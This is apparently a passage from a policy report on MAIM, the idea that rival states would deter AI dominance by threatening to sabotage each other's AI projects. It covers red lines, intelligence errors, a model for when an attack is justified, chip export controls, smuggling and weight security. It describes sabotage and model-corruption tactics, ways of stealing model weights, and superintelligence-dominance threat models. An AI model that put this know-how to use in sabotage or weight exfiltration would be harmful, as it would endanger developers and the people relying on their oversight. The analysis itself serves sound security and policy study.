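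Both sides are partly right, because they are describing attacks on different things. A model is easy to copy and store elsewhere, so blowing up a building wouldn't eliminate it. But a model needs a great many chips to do the work of thousands of automated researchers, and few companies can make replacements. An attack on software might therefore delay the developer by days or weeks, while destroying a large data centre might delay it by months.

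The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If China destroyed half of that, the United States would still have eight times as much, and China would have to destroy about 94 percent to bring the two level. But much of the American hardware serves paying customers, and the government would have to take it from them to replace what a sabotaged project had lost. Attacking the chip supply would do more lasting harm, but China's own AI companies depend on many of the same suppliers.

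Delaney suggests that China could make the American military stop trusting an American model with sensitive work by corrupting the model, or merely by claiming to have done so. If the developers couldn't find the fault, they wouldn't know which of their earlier copies were safe to use. This might delay a military advantage more than a missile would, although a developer could decide that China was bluffing and keep using the model.

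MIRI describes two AI war games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but MIRI's analyst had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles halted AI development. The sample is small, and the organisers decide the effect of each attack using their own judgment.

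This evidence suggests that sabotage could delay a project but is unlikely to stop one permanently. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it will then mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay, and all three imply about a 25 percent chance that the United States will back down after one. Even as a critic of MAIM, Delaney therefore thinks serious sabotage is quite likely, though he is much less sure that it would end in a settlement.

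### What some months are worth

A rival that only wants to stay close may need only to delay the leader. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. An attack that delayed American developers by six months would then erase nearly the whole lead.

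Timing would matter more than the length of the delay. In the earlier example, a leader four months ahead speeds up its research tenfold and gains about a 1,000-fold advantage. If sabotage delayed the leader by a month before the speed-up began, while the rival kept working, that advantage would fall to about 180-fold. A four-month delay would eliminate the lead.

Sabotaging the leader's project narrows the gap only if the leader doesn't sabotage the rival in return. If both lose six months, the gap stays the same, and the delay then helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer or to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja see Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a stopgap for the years before states can properly check on one another.

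Stealing a rival's AI model might achieve much the same thing as sabotaging its project, with less risk. One reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing a model's weights is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But a state with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power still couldn't run as many copies of the model, so theft alone might not be enough once AI systems were doing the research.

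Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful against a rival that ignores it. They say the rival has to spend money on protection, may avoid the most provocative methods, and reveals its hostile intentions if it fortifies its sites anyway. The first two claims are reasonable, but the third is weak. A government might fortify a data centre simply because other governments have threatened to attack it.

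Nuclear history shows that it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an attack delayed a rival's programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret weapons programme. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, but historians disagree about whether the bombing caused the delay or made the danger worse.

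*Against racing to AGI* predicts that a similar standoff over AI would be temporary, because better chips and methods will let developers achieve more with fewer resources, leaving fewer large targets to sabotage. It also suggests that several stable years could make AI itself more dangerous. Each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

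### Who can make the threat

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. China and the United States have the spies, hackers and missiles to attempt both. Other states have only some of these means.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a state in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Because Russia has no leading AI project to give up, it could threaten the United States but couldn't offer the mutual restraint that makes backing down worthwhile.

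American allies would also have reason to worry about a loss of control, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe. An ally that relies on American troops is very unlikely to bomb an American data centre. But the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could slow a project by withholding them, if it were willing to break with Washington.

Smaller powers can threaten data centres within range of their weapons. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) reports that Iran struck back with missiles and drones after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. Vogt and Kollars expect very large data-centre campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. Iran also declared data centres in the Gulf states to be legitimate targets, according to *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in the partisan socialist newspaper *Workers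 World* that cites *Wired*. Iran was threatening retaliation in a war already under way, not trying to prevent superintelligence. But its threat shows that a state can endanger another's AI without having advanced AI of its own, and that American companies take on a new risk when they build in the Gulf.

### A doctrine without a government

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as of December 2026. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, has been urging policymakers to implement it.

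The closest thing to an official debate began with a report for the think tank CNAS by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. It considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation, because states already tolerate them to some extent. He calls bombing the most dangerous option and says it would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. AzerNews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to study such scenarios in advance.

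*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the idea could enter American policy. The editorial made no threat against American data centres. When Amodei called in September for the United States to maintain its limits on chip sales to China, China's Foreign Ministry responded even more mildly. It warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and said that all parties should work together, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

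These reactions support Wildeford and Delaney's point that governments treat training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start seeing some AI projects as acts of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but norms about nuclear weapons changed after atomic bombs destroyed two cities, and governments have not yet seen comparable proof of the danger from any AI project.

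Washington would also have to accept that its own projects should remain open to attack. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that believes this has strong reason to protect its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney write that it could do so by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying the sites and hiding how far the work has progressed.

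Governments may still be secretly preparing to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to study a rival's AI. Such preparations would help in a crisis, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

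## When to act: red lines, observation and the risk of war

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to decide when to carry out the threat. Attacking too early may start a war over a harmless project, while waiting too long may give the rival time to build an AI that can defend the project. States often manage this kind of problem with a red line, a stated or understood threshold that triggers a response when crossed.

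### Four places to draw the line

A useful red line has to pass three tests, according to MIRI. The rival can't do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the threatening state can see the crossing, and both governments know in advance where the line is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully automated AI research as the line. The table compares it with three alternatives, and the entries are rough judgements:

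| Red line | Clarity | Visibility from abroad | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set amount of compute | High, because it is a number | Fair, because satellites can see a data centre but not what it is running | Probably months or years |
| Fully automated AI research | Fair on paper, poor in practice | Poor without spies or inspectors | Disputed, from days to years |
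| A capability shown in a test | High, if both sides accept the test | Poor, unless the developer publishes the result | Possibly none, if the capability is itself a weapon |
| A declared aim of building superintelligence | Low, because companies exaggerate | Complete | Probably years |

American companies have already crossed the last of these lines. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the major American laboratories all name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese laboratories talk about national leadership in AI by 2030. A red line based on declared aims would penalise developers for stating their goals openly and miss any project that kept its goal quiet.

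Tested capabilities have a similar problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three critical capabilities: expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattack and fully autonomous AI research. Models have arguably reached two, since o3 beat most of the virologists it was compared with and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cyber capability. No government is known to have sabotaged OpenAI in response. A developer may also cross such a line by accident. MIRI points out that nobody can predict exactly how good the next model will be at a given task, and that developers can improve a model a great deal after training it.

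MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, so a rival would have time to respond. But the line would forbid a lot of harmless AI, and it would need regular revision as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

Fully automated research is the red line closest to the danger, but a developer can approach it in small steps, a tactic known as "salami slicing". An AI first writes the code, then runs the experiments, then chooses which experiments to run, and the developer doesn't obviously cross the line on any particular day. A company could even keep one person to approve each day's plan and claim that its research was not fully automated.

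Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own would be a clear case, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but the American power grid has never been taken down by one.

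The objection that red lines are too vague mostly fails, because a vague threat can deter: an attacker is cautious when it doesn't know how the victim will respond. The objection that nobody can monitor red lines stands. A government knows when its own grid has failed, but it might not know that a rival's laboratory had handed over its research to AI. Uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed the line is much more dangerous than uncertainty about the response, because it can lead a frightened government to attack a project that is still permitted.

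Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the term "AGI" means too little to serve as a red line. They expect governments to clarify their lines through regular talks and, if those fail, through mild attacks that show the rival it has gone too far. But a mild attack is a poor way to communicate a red line. If it is covert, the developer may mistake it for a software fault, and even a developer that recognises sabotage may not know which activity provoked it.

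A red line based only on the leader's progress can also mislead because, as Delaney points out, superintelligence has no threshold that automatically makes the first country to cross it supreme. The threat depends on the gap between the two countries. Automated research in America would frighten China much less if Chinese laboratories started it in the same month. A government therefore has to judge its own progress as well as its rival's, and catching up may be an alternative to attacking.

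### What spies can and can't see

Even a well-chosen red line is useless if a government can't tell when its rival crosses it. Arnold thinks governments will watch chips, computing power and data centres because they are easy to count, and will miss new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American competitors spent on theirs. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

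The opposite mistake is to see a threat that isn't there. In Arnold's example, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates.

Progress may also be spread over many laboratories and sites. Arnold thinks China can observe American progress more easily than the United States can observe China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though China's open models reveal something about its progress. This suggests that the United States is more likely to misjudge China than the reverse. But Chinese analysts can also read too much into what they see. For example, an American executive who tells investors that superintelligence is two years away may be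 exaggerating to attract investment, but Chinese analysts can't safely assume that.

Spying itself creates suspicion, because an agent who copies files to learn how far a project has got may also be stealing its methods, and the victim can't easily tell the difference. Arnold adds that a state has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is, because a rival that underestimates the project won't attack it.

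Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and prepare attacks with or without MAIM, and that inspections would make misjudgements less likely. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't solve it. The inspections don't exist, and Arnold fears that the AI tools meant to assist them will arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

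MIRI also argues that the plan for getting inspections is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state can demand them by threatening sabotage. But if the state needs inspectors to tell whether its rival has crossed a red line, the rival has little reason to take a threat to attack over that line seriously until the inspectors have arrived. MIRI thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but calls this blackmail that states would have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer inspections to a race that each treats as a national emergency. That preference gives both sides a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't make the original threat more credible, so MIRI's objection largely holds.

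The remaining dispute is about time. MIRI fears that automated research could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after a recursion starts. A government needs time to notice the change, check the evidence and agree on what to do. If that takes three months, the AI in the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up would be about 180 times as capable by the time the government acted. If automation only doubled the pace, the AI would be less than three times as capable.

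Nothing measured so far resembles the tenfold case, which favours Hendrycks and Khoja for now. But their argument depends on a recursion fast enough to bring dominance yet slow enough for a government to interrupt, and nobody knows whether a real recursion would meet both conditions.

### Would the threat itself cause a war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a well-designed threat would make war more likely. Each government would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and because neither could tell when the critical moment had come, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat might also fail when it was most needed, because a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

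Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction let both superpowers wait, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger on the race. In their view, a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression, and sabotaging it is self-defence. They argue that the temptation to attack already exists, and that talks, inspections and clear steps of escalation would make it less dangerous.

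The two sides compare MAIM with different alternatives. Rules for sabotage are an improvement if governments will prepare attacks whatever anyone advises, but a doctrine of sabotage could persuade governments that aren't yet considering attacks to start. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. On that evidence, RAND's objection is strong today, but it would weaken if a recursion were clearly under way, because governments would then be frightened with or without a doctrine.

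### The odds that would justify an attack

A simple model shows how much a government would need to believe before sabotage made sense. All the numbers are illustrative. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the rival's project brings dominance if nobody interferes
- *L* be the loss to the threatening state if the rival becomes dominant
- *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project
- *q* be the chance that sabotage leads to war
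- *W* be the cost of that war

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, the loss is (1 − *s*)*pL* + *qW*, because the project may survive and a war may follow. Attacking is therefore better only if

*p* > *qW* / (*sL*)

| Case | *q* | *W* | *s* | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.2 | 60 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Less reliable sabotage | 0.2 | 60 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.6 |
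| A war twice as bad as dominance | 0.2 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 |
| The same war and less reliable sabotage | 0.2 | 200 | 0.2 | 100 | 2, so never |
| Dominance ten times as bad | 0.2 | 60 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.024 |

Setting the harm from war at 60 might suit a limited conventional war. Leaders who expected a nuclear war would use a much higher figure, and if sabotage were unreliable, they would never attack. But leaders who thought dominance would be permanent might set *L* at 1,000, and a 2.4 percent chance would be enough to justify an attack. As people make more absolute claims about superintelligence, governments need less evidence to justify attacking.

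### How a false alarm leads to an attack

In the model, *p* is known, but a government would have only a warning from its intelligence agencies. If every real project would bring dominance, *p* is the chance that the suspected project is real. In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of suspected projects are real, and the agencies detect 80 percent of those but also raise a false alarm over 20 percent of the harmless ones.

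Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 100 would be real and 900 harmless. Alarms would go off for 80 of the real projects and 180 of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is therefore 80 out of 260, or about 31 percent.

Under the starting assumptions, the chance that the alarm is real is 31 percent, which is above the 24 percent threshold for attacking. The government therefore attacks, although the alarm is false about 69 percent of the time. If sabotage works only 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 60 percent and the government holds back.

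Attacking after all 260 alarms would stop 40 bids for dominance and start 52 wars, 36 of them over harmless projects. This policy still comes out ahead in the model because *W* sets the harm of a war at only 60 percent of the harm of a rival's dominance. A government that finds this result absurd has set *W* too low.

The result also depends on the assumption that 10 percent of suspected projects are real, a share nobody can measure. If only 5 percent were real, a project that set off an alarm would have a 17 percent chance of being real, and the government would not attack.

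Waiting for a second source is often better than either attacking immediately or doing nothing. If an independent source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance that the project is real rises to 64 percent. If the second source finds nothing, the chance falls back to 10 percent. Attacking only after two alarms reduces the expected loss from about 27 to 23 if the delay doesn't make sabotage harder. Even if it does, waiting is still better until the chance of successful sabotage falls from 50 to about 33 percent.

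The benefit disappears if the second source repeats the first. Two reports based on the same intercepted message, or two analysts who ask the same chatbot, can be mistaken for two pieces of evidence when they provide only one.

### The Chinese ship

Something like this seems to have happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the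 mistake into the report, which circulated through the military.

Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

The story needs some caution because it rests on CNN's four anonymous sources, and later articles repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The claim that a war almost began is a source's guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident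 could have led to human extinction, but that would have required several further steps.

If CNN's account is right, the analyst's second use of AI made the claim look more official without adding any evidence. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that the US government has no single standard for checking AI output, and that some officials feel pressure to produce intelligence faster. Suppose that, in the model, this haste raises the rate of false alarms from 20 to 30 percent without anyone noticing. The government would still believe that an alarm means a 31 percent chance of a real project, when the true chance is 23 percent. It would then attack even though the true chance is below its own threshold for attacking.

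In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. A search can settle a dispute about a ship's cargo, but it would reveal less about how a data centre is being used, because its chips look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or designing the next AI.

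The 2026 case is also somewhat reassuring, because someone checked in time. The operation was urgent, but nobody believed the ship would make China invincible if it reached port. Officials who feared that a rival was days away from superintelligence would face much more pressure to skip the check.

### What the model leaves out

A rival whose project is sabotaged may sabotage the attacker's AI work in return without starting a war. If the attacker expected to lose 10 units' worth of that work, the starting threshold would rise from 24 to 44 percent, and a single alarm would no longer justify an attack. The leader has more AI to lose, but a lagging state that can't risk falling further behind might fear retaliation more.

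Other omissions make sabotage look less attractive than it might be. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a race could lead to war even without sabotage. If the risk of war were 20 percent with sabotage and 10 percent without it, only the extra 10 points should count against sabotage, and the threshold would fall to 12 percent.

The model also assumes that sabotage either stops the project or fails. A delay is more likely, and it is worth less than *L* unless the government can use the extra time. Starting low on the escalation ladder would carry less risk of war.

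The rival's fears are harder to include. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither government wants war or has a dangerous project, as long as each believes the other is about to act. Each preparation for sabotage then raises the chance of an attack, so a government can't treat *q* and *p* as fixed when deciding what to do.

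### Making it safer to wait

Mazarr would reduce these pressures by making both countries better able to survive an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to sabotage each other's AI, while continuing to watch each other and develop their own systems. He would also have the United States disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, protect its other networks and prepare to recover from disruption. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise draws on the Cold War to argue for an AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks.

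He assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, no state would gain total dominance in a single month, and a rival would have little reason to risk an attack. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still attack, even if they were wrong.

If defending data centres cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 20 percent, the model's threshold for attacking rises from 24 to 60 percent, and a single alarm no longer triggers an attack. But the same defences would also protect a real bid for dominance, which is why supporters of MAIM want large AI projects to remain vulnerable.

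A lagging state can avoid that dilemma by protecting everything else. Well-protected power grids, stockpiles of medical equipment and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike all reduce what it would lose to a more capable rival. If they halve *L* from 100 to 50, the starting threshold doubles to 48 percent. The state can then ignore a single alarm without trusting its rival, and these measures don't add any protection to the rival's AI project.

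## Keeping chips, models and dangerous capabilities from others

A state that fears what others might do with advanced AI can try to stop them from getting it, which is called nonproliferation. Governments can restrict access to chips, to model weights, or to the dangerous things a model will do for its users. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend all three controls against rogue actors and rely on deterrence to restrain rival great powers. US export policy also tries to hold back China, which makes its own chips and has some of the world's best AI developers.

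| Control | Against a rogue actor | Against a great power with its own industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: licences, tracking, location checks, remote authorisation | Can stop it from training a model, but running a downloaded one takes few chips | Limits how much AI it can train and run until its own factories catch up |
| Weights: security against hackers and insiders | Strong, unless someone publishes a comparable model | Weak against a determined intelligence service |
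| Access: safeguards, customer checks, staged release | Stops many unskilled users, unless they switch to an open-weight model | Little, because it can build its own model |

The controls have to keep a dangerous capability from terrorist groups altogether, because a group might need to use it only once. China will probably reach any given capability eventually, so the controls can only affect how far behind it stays.

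### Chips compared with uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which governments learned to track in the nuclear age. The comparison works well for production, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips and depends on ASML's machines. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that smuggles them has to keep smuggling, whereas bomb-grade uranium stays usable for generations.

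The comparison is much weaker when it comes to use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same AI chip can answer customers' questions and then help design a pathogen. Companies buy millions of these chips for ordinary work, and customers abroad can rent them over the internet.

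The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls every year. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb.

### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, training it in three years will take 27 times fewer operations, or about 4 × 10^24. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take 216 times fewer, or about 5 × 10^23. The table converts these figures into numbers of chips, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100. The last column uses 750 chips because a US rule of November 2026 starts to require a licence at roughly that number.

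| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed in three years | Chips for a 90-day training run | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | about 32,000 | almost 11 years |
| Threefold | about 4 × 10^24 | about 1,200 | about 5 months |
| Sixfold | about 5 × 10^23 | about 150 | 18 days |

Nobody knows the true rate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95 percent range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over three years, the total gain at the fast end of that range would be 25 times the gain at the slow end. Dario Amodei guessed fourfold a year in January 2025. Sixfold is therefore on the high side, but the Epoch estimate covers only the years to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

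Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, the last row overstates what a group with 150 chips could do. The group would also need skilled staff and good data. The chips might cost $6 million, which a rich criminal organisation could afford.

As AI becomes more efficient, a given capability requires less computing power, which weakens chip controls more against terrorists than against China. If the United States has 16 times China's computing power, it still has 16 times as much after both have become more efficient. But a terrorist group only needs enough computing power for a particular dangerous capability, however far ahead others are. Chip controls can delay rogue actors for some years, leaving time to fix software and prepare for epidemics, but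 they can't keep a given capability out of reach permanently.

### What Washington allows China to buy

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, which is now two generations behind the newest ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department judges each application to export such chips to China separately, instead of presuming that it will refuse. A seller may ship China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

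That cap would let China buy a third of the two countries' combined supply, so it would not preserve much of a lead in H200s. The American advantage would have to come from newer chips, which the Commerce Department still refuses by default to license for export to China.

Beijing then restricted the imports itself. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more Chinese buyers had American licences. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On the assumptions in the table, those chips could do a 10^26 training run in about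 five days if someone could link them together. In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

### Chips for rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. That amount is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

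The rule has provisions against the obvious ways around it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that computing power still counts when a middleman uses it to train models for a Chinese company. A supplier that can't get information about a data centre's customers has to assume that the rule applies. An operator may also need a licence to start renting chips it has already installed to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the chips are going to a US-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements.

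A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and use them to run models, though not for one large training run. A terrorist group that rents 50 chips to run a downloaded model is far below the threshold, so export rules of this kind are unlikely to catch it.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China were about $10 billion a year. Not all of the forecast loss involves Chinese customers, and Nvidia expects other buyers to take the chips, but the figures suggest China may have obtained more computing power by renting than by buying legally.

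Congress may soon go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, though Congress had yet to pass the package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then extend US controls to foreign suppliers such as ASML. The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling. In November the White House was advising lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

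### Smugglers and a hair dryer

In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The FBI alleges he sold them to the Chinese government (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026)). Prosecutors say he sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

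A larger case, in which one broker has pleaded guilty, involves a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the people behind the scheme diverted at least $510 million worth to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, they filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy an American inspector and used a hair dryer to move the labels onto them.

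If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $510 million buys about 13,000 chips and $2.5 billion buys about 62,000. The table's 10^26 training run needs 32,000. Smuggling on this scale could therefore matter to a national AI programme, and these are only the schemes that investigators found. Some routes may not involve smuggling at first. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

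### How a chip could prove where it is

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to China. Exporters might use inspections, written assurances from customers or a signal from the chip itself.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be no more than 750 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in mainland China, unless someone had extracted the chip's secret key. But the check wouldn't show whether a Chinese company was renting the chip.

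In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that some cloud companies outside the United States will have to run its location software.

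Inspections are a weaker option. Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which would give operators time to prepare. The dummy servers support her point. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement.

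Remote authorisation would go further than tracking, because a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission. A stolen chip might be useless within a month. This would be a powerful control on smuggling, but a great power has good reason to refuse chips that its rival can switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

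### Guarding the weights

In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest keeps out amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. According to the report, protection against such states would need much more investment over several years.

Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave their servers. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, which would give security staff time to notice. Text answers need little capacity, so the cap would slow customers much less than thieves. Developers can also encrypt the weights, keep fewer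 copies and require two people to approve any access.

Insiders are harder to stop because developers have to trust some employees. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to benefit China. He had pasted material into a notes application and saved it as PDFs. Model weights are far too large to copy that way, but an engineer with legitimate access could help outside hackers steal them. Security that stops a criminal gang may still fail against an intelligence service that can bribe an employee or threaten the employee's family.

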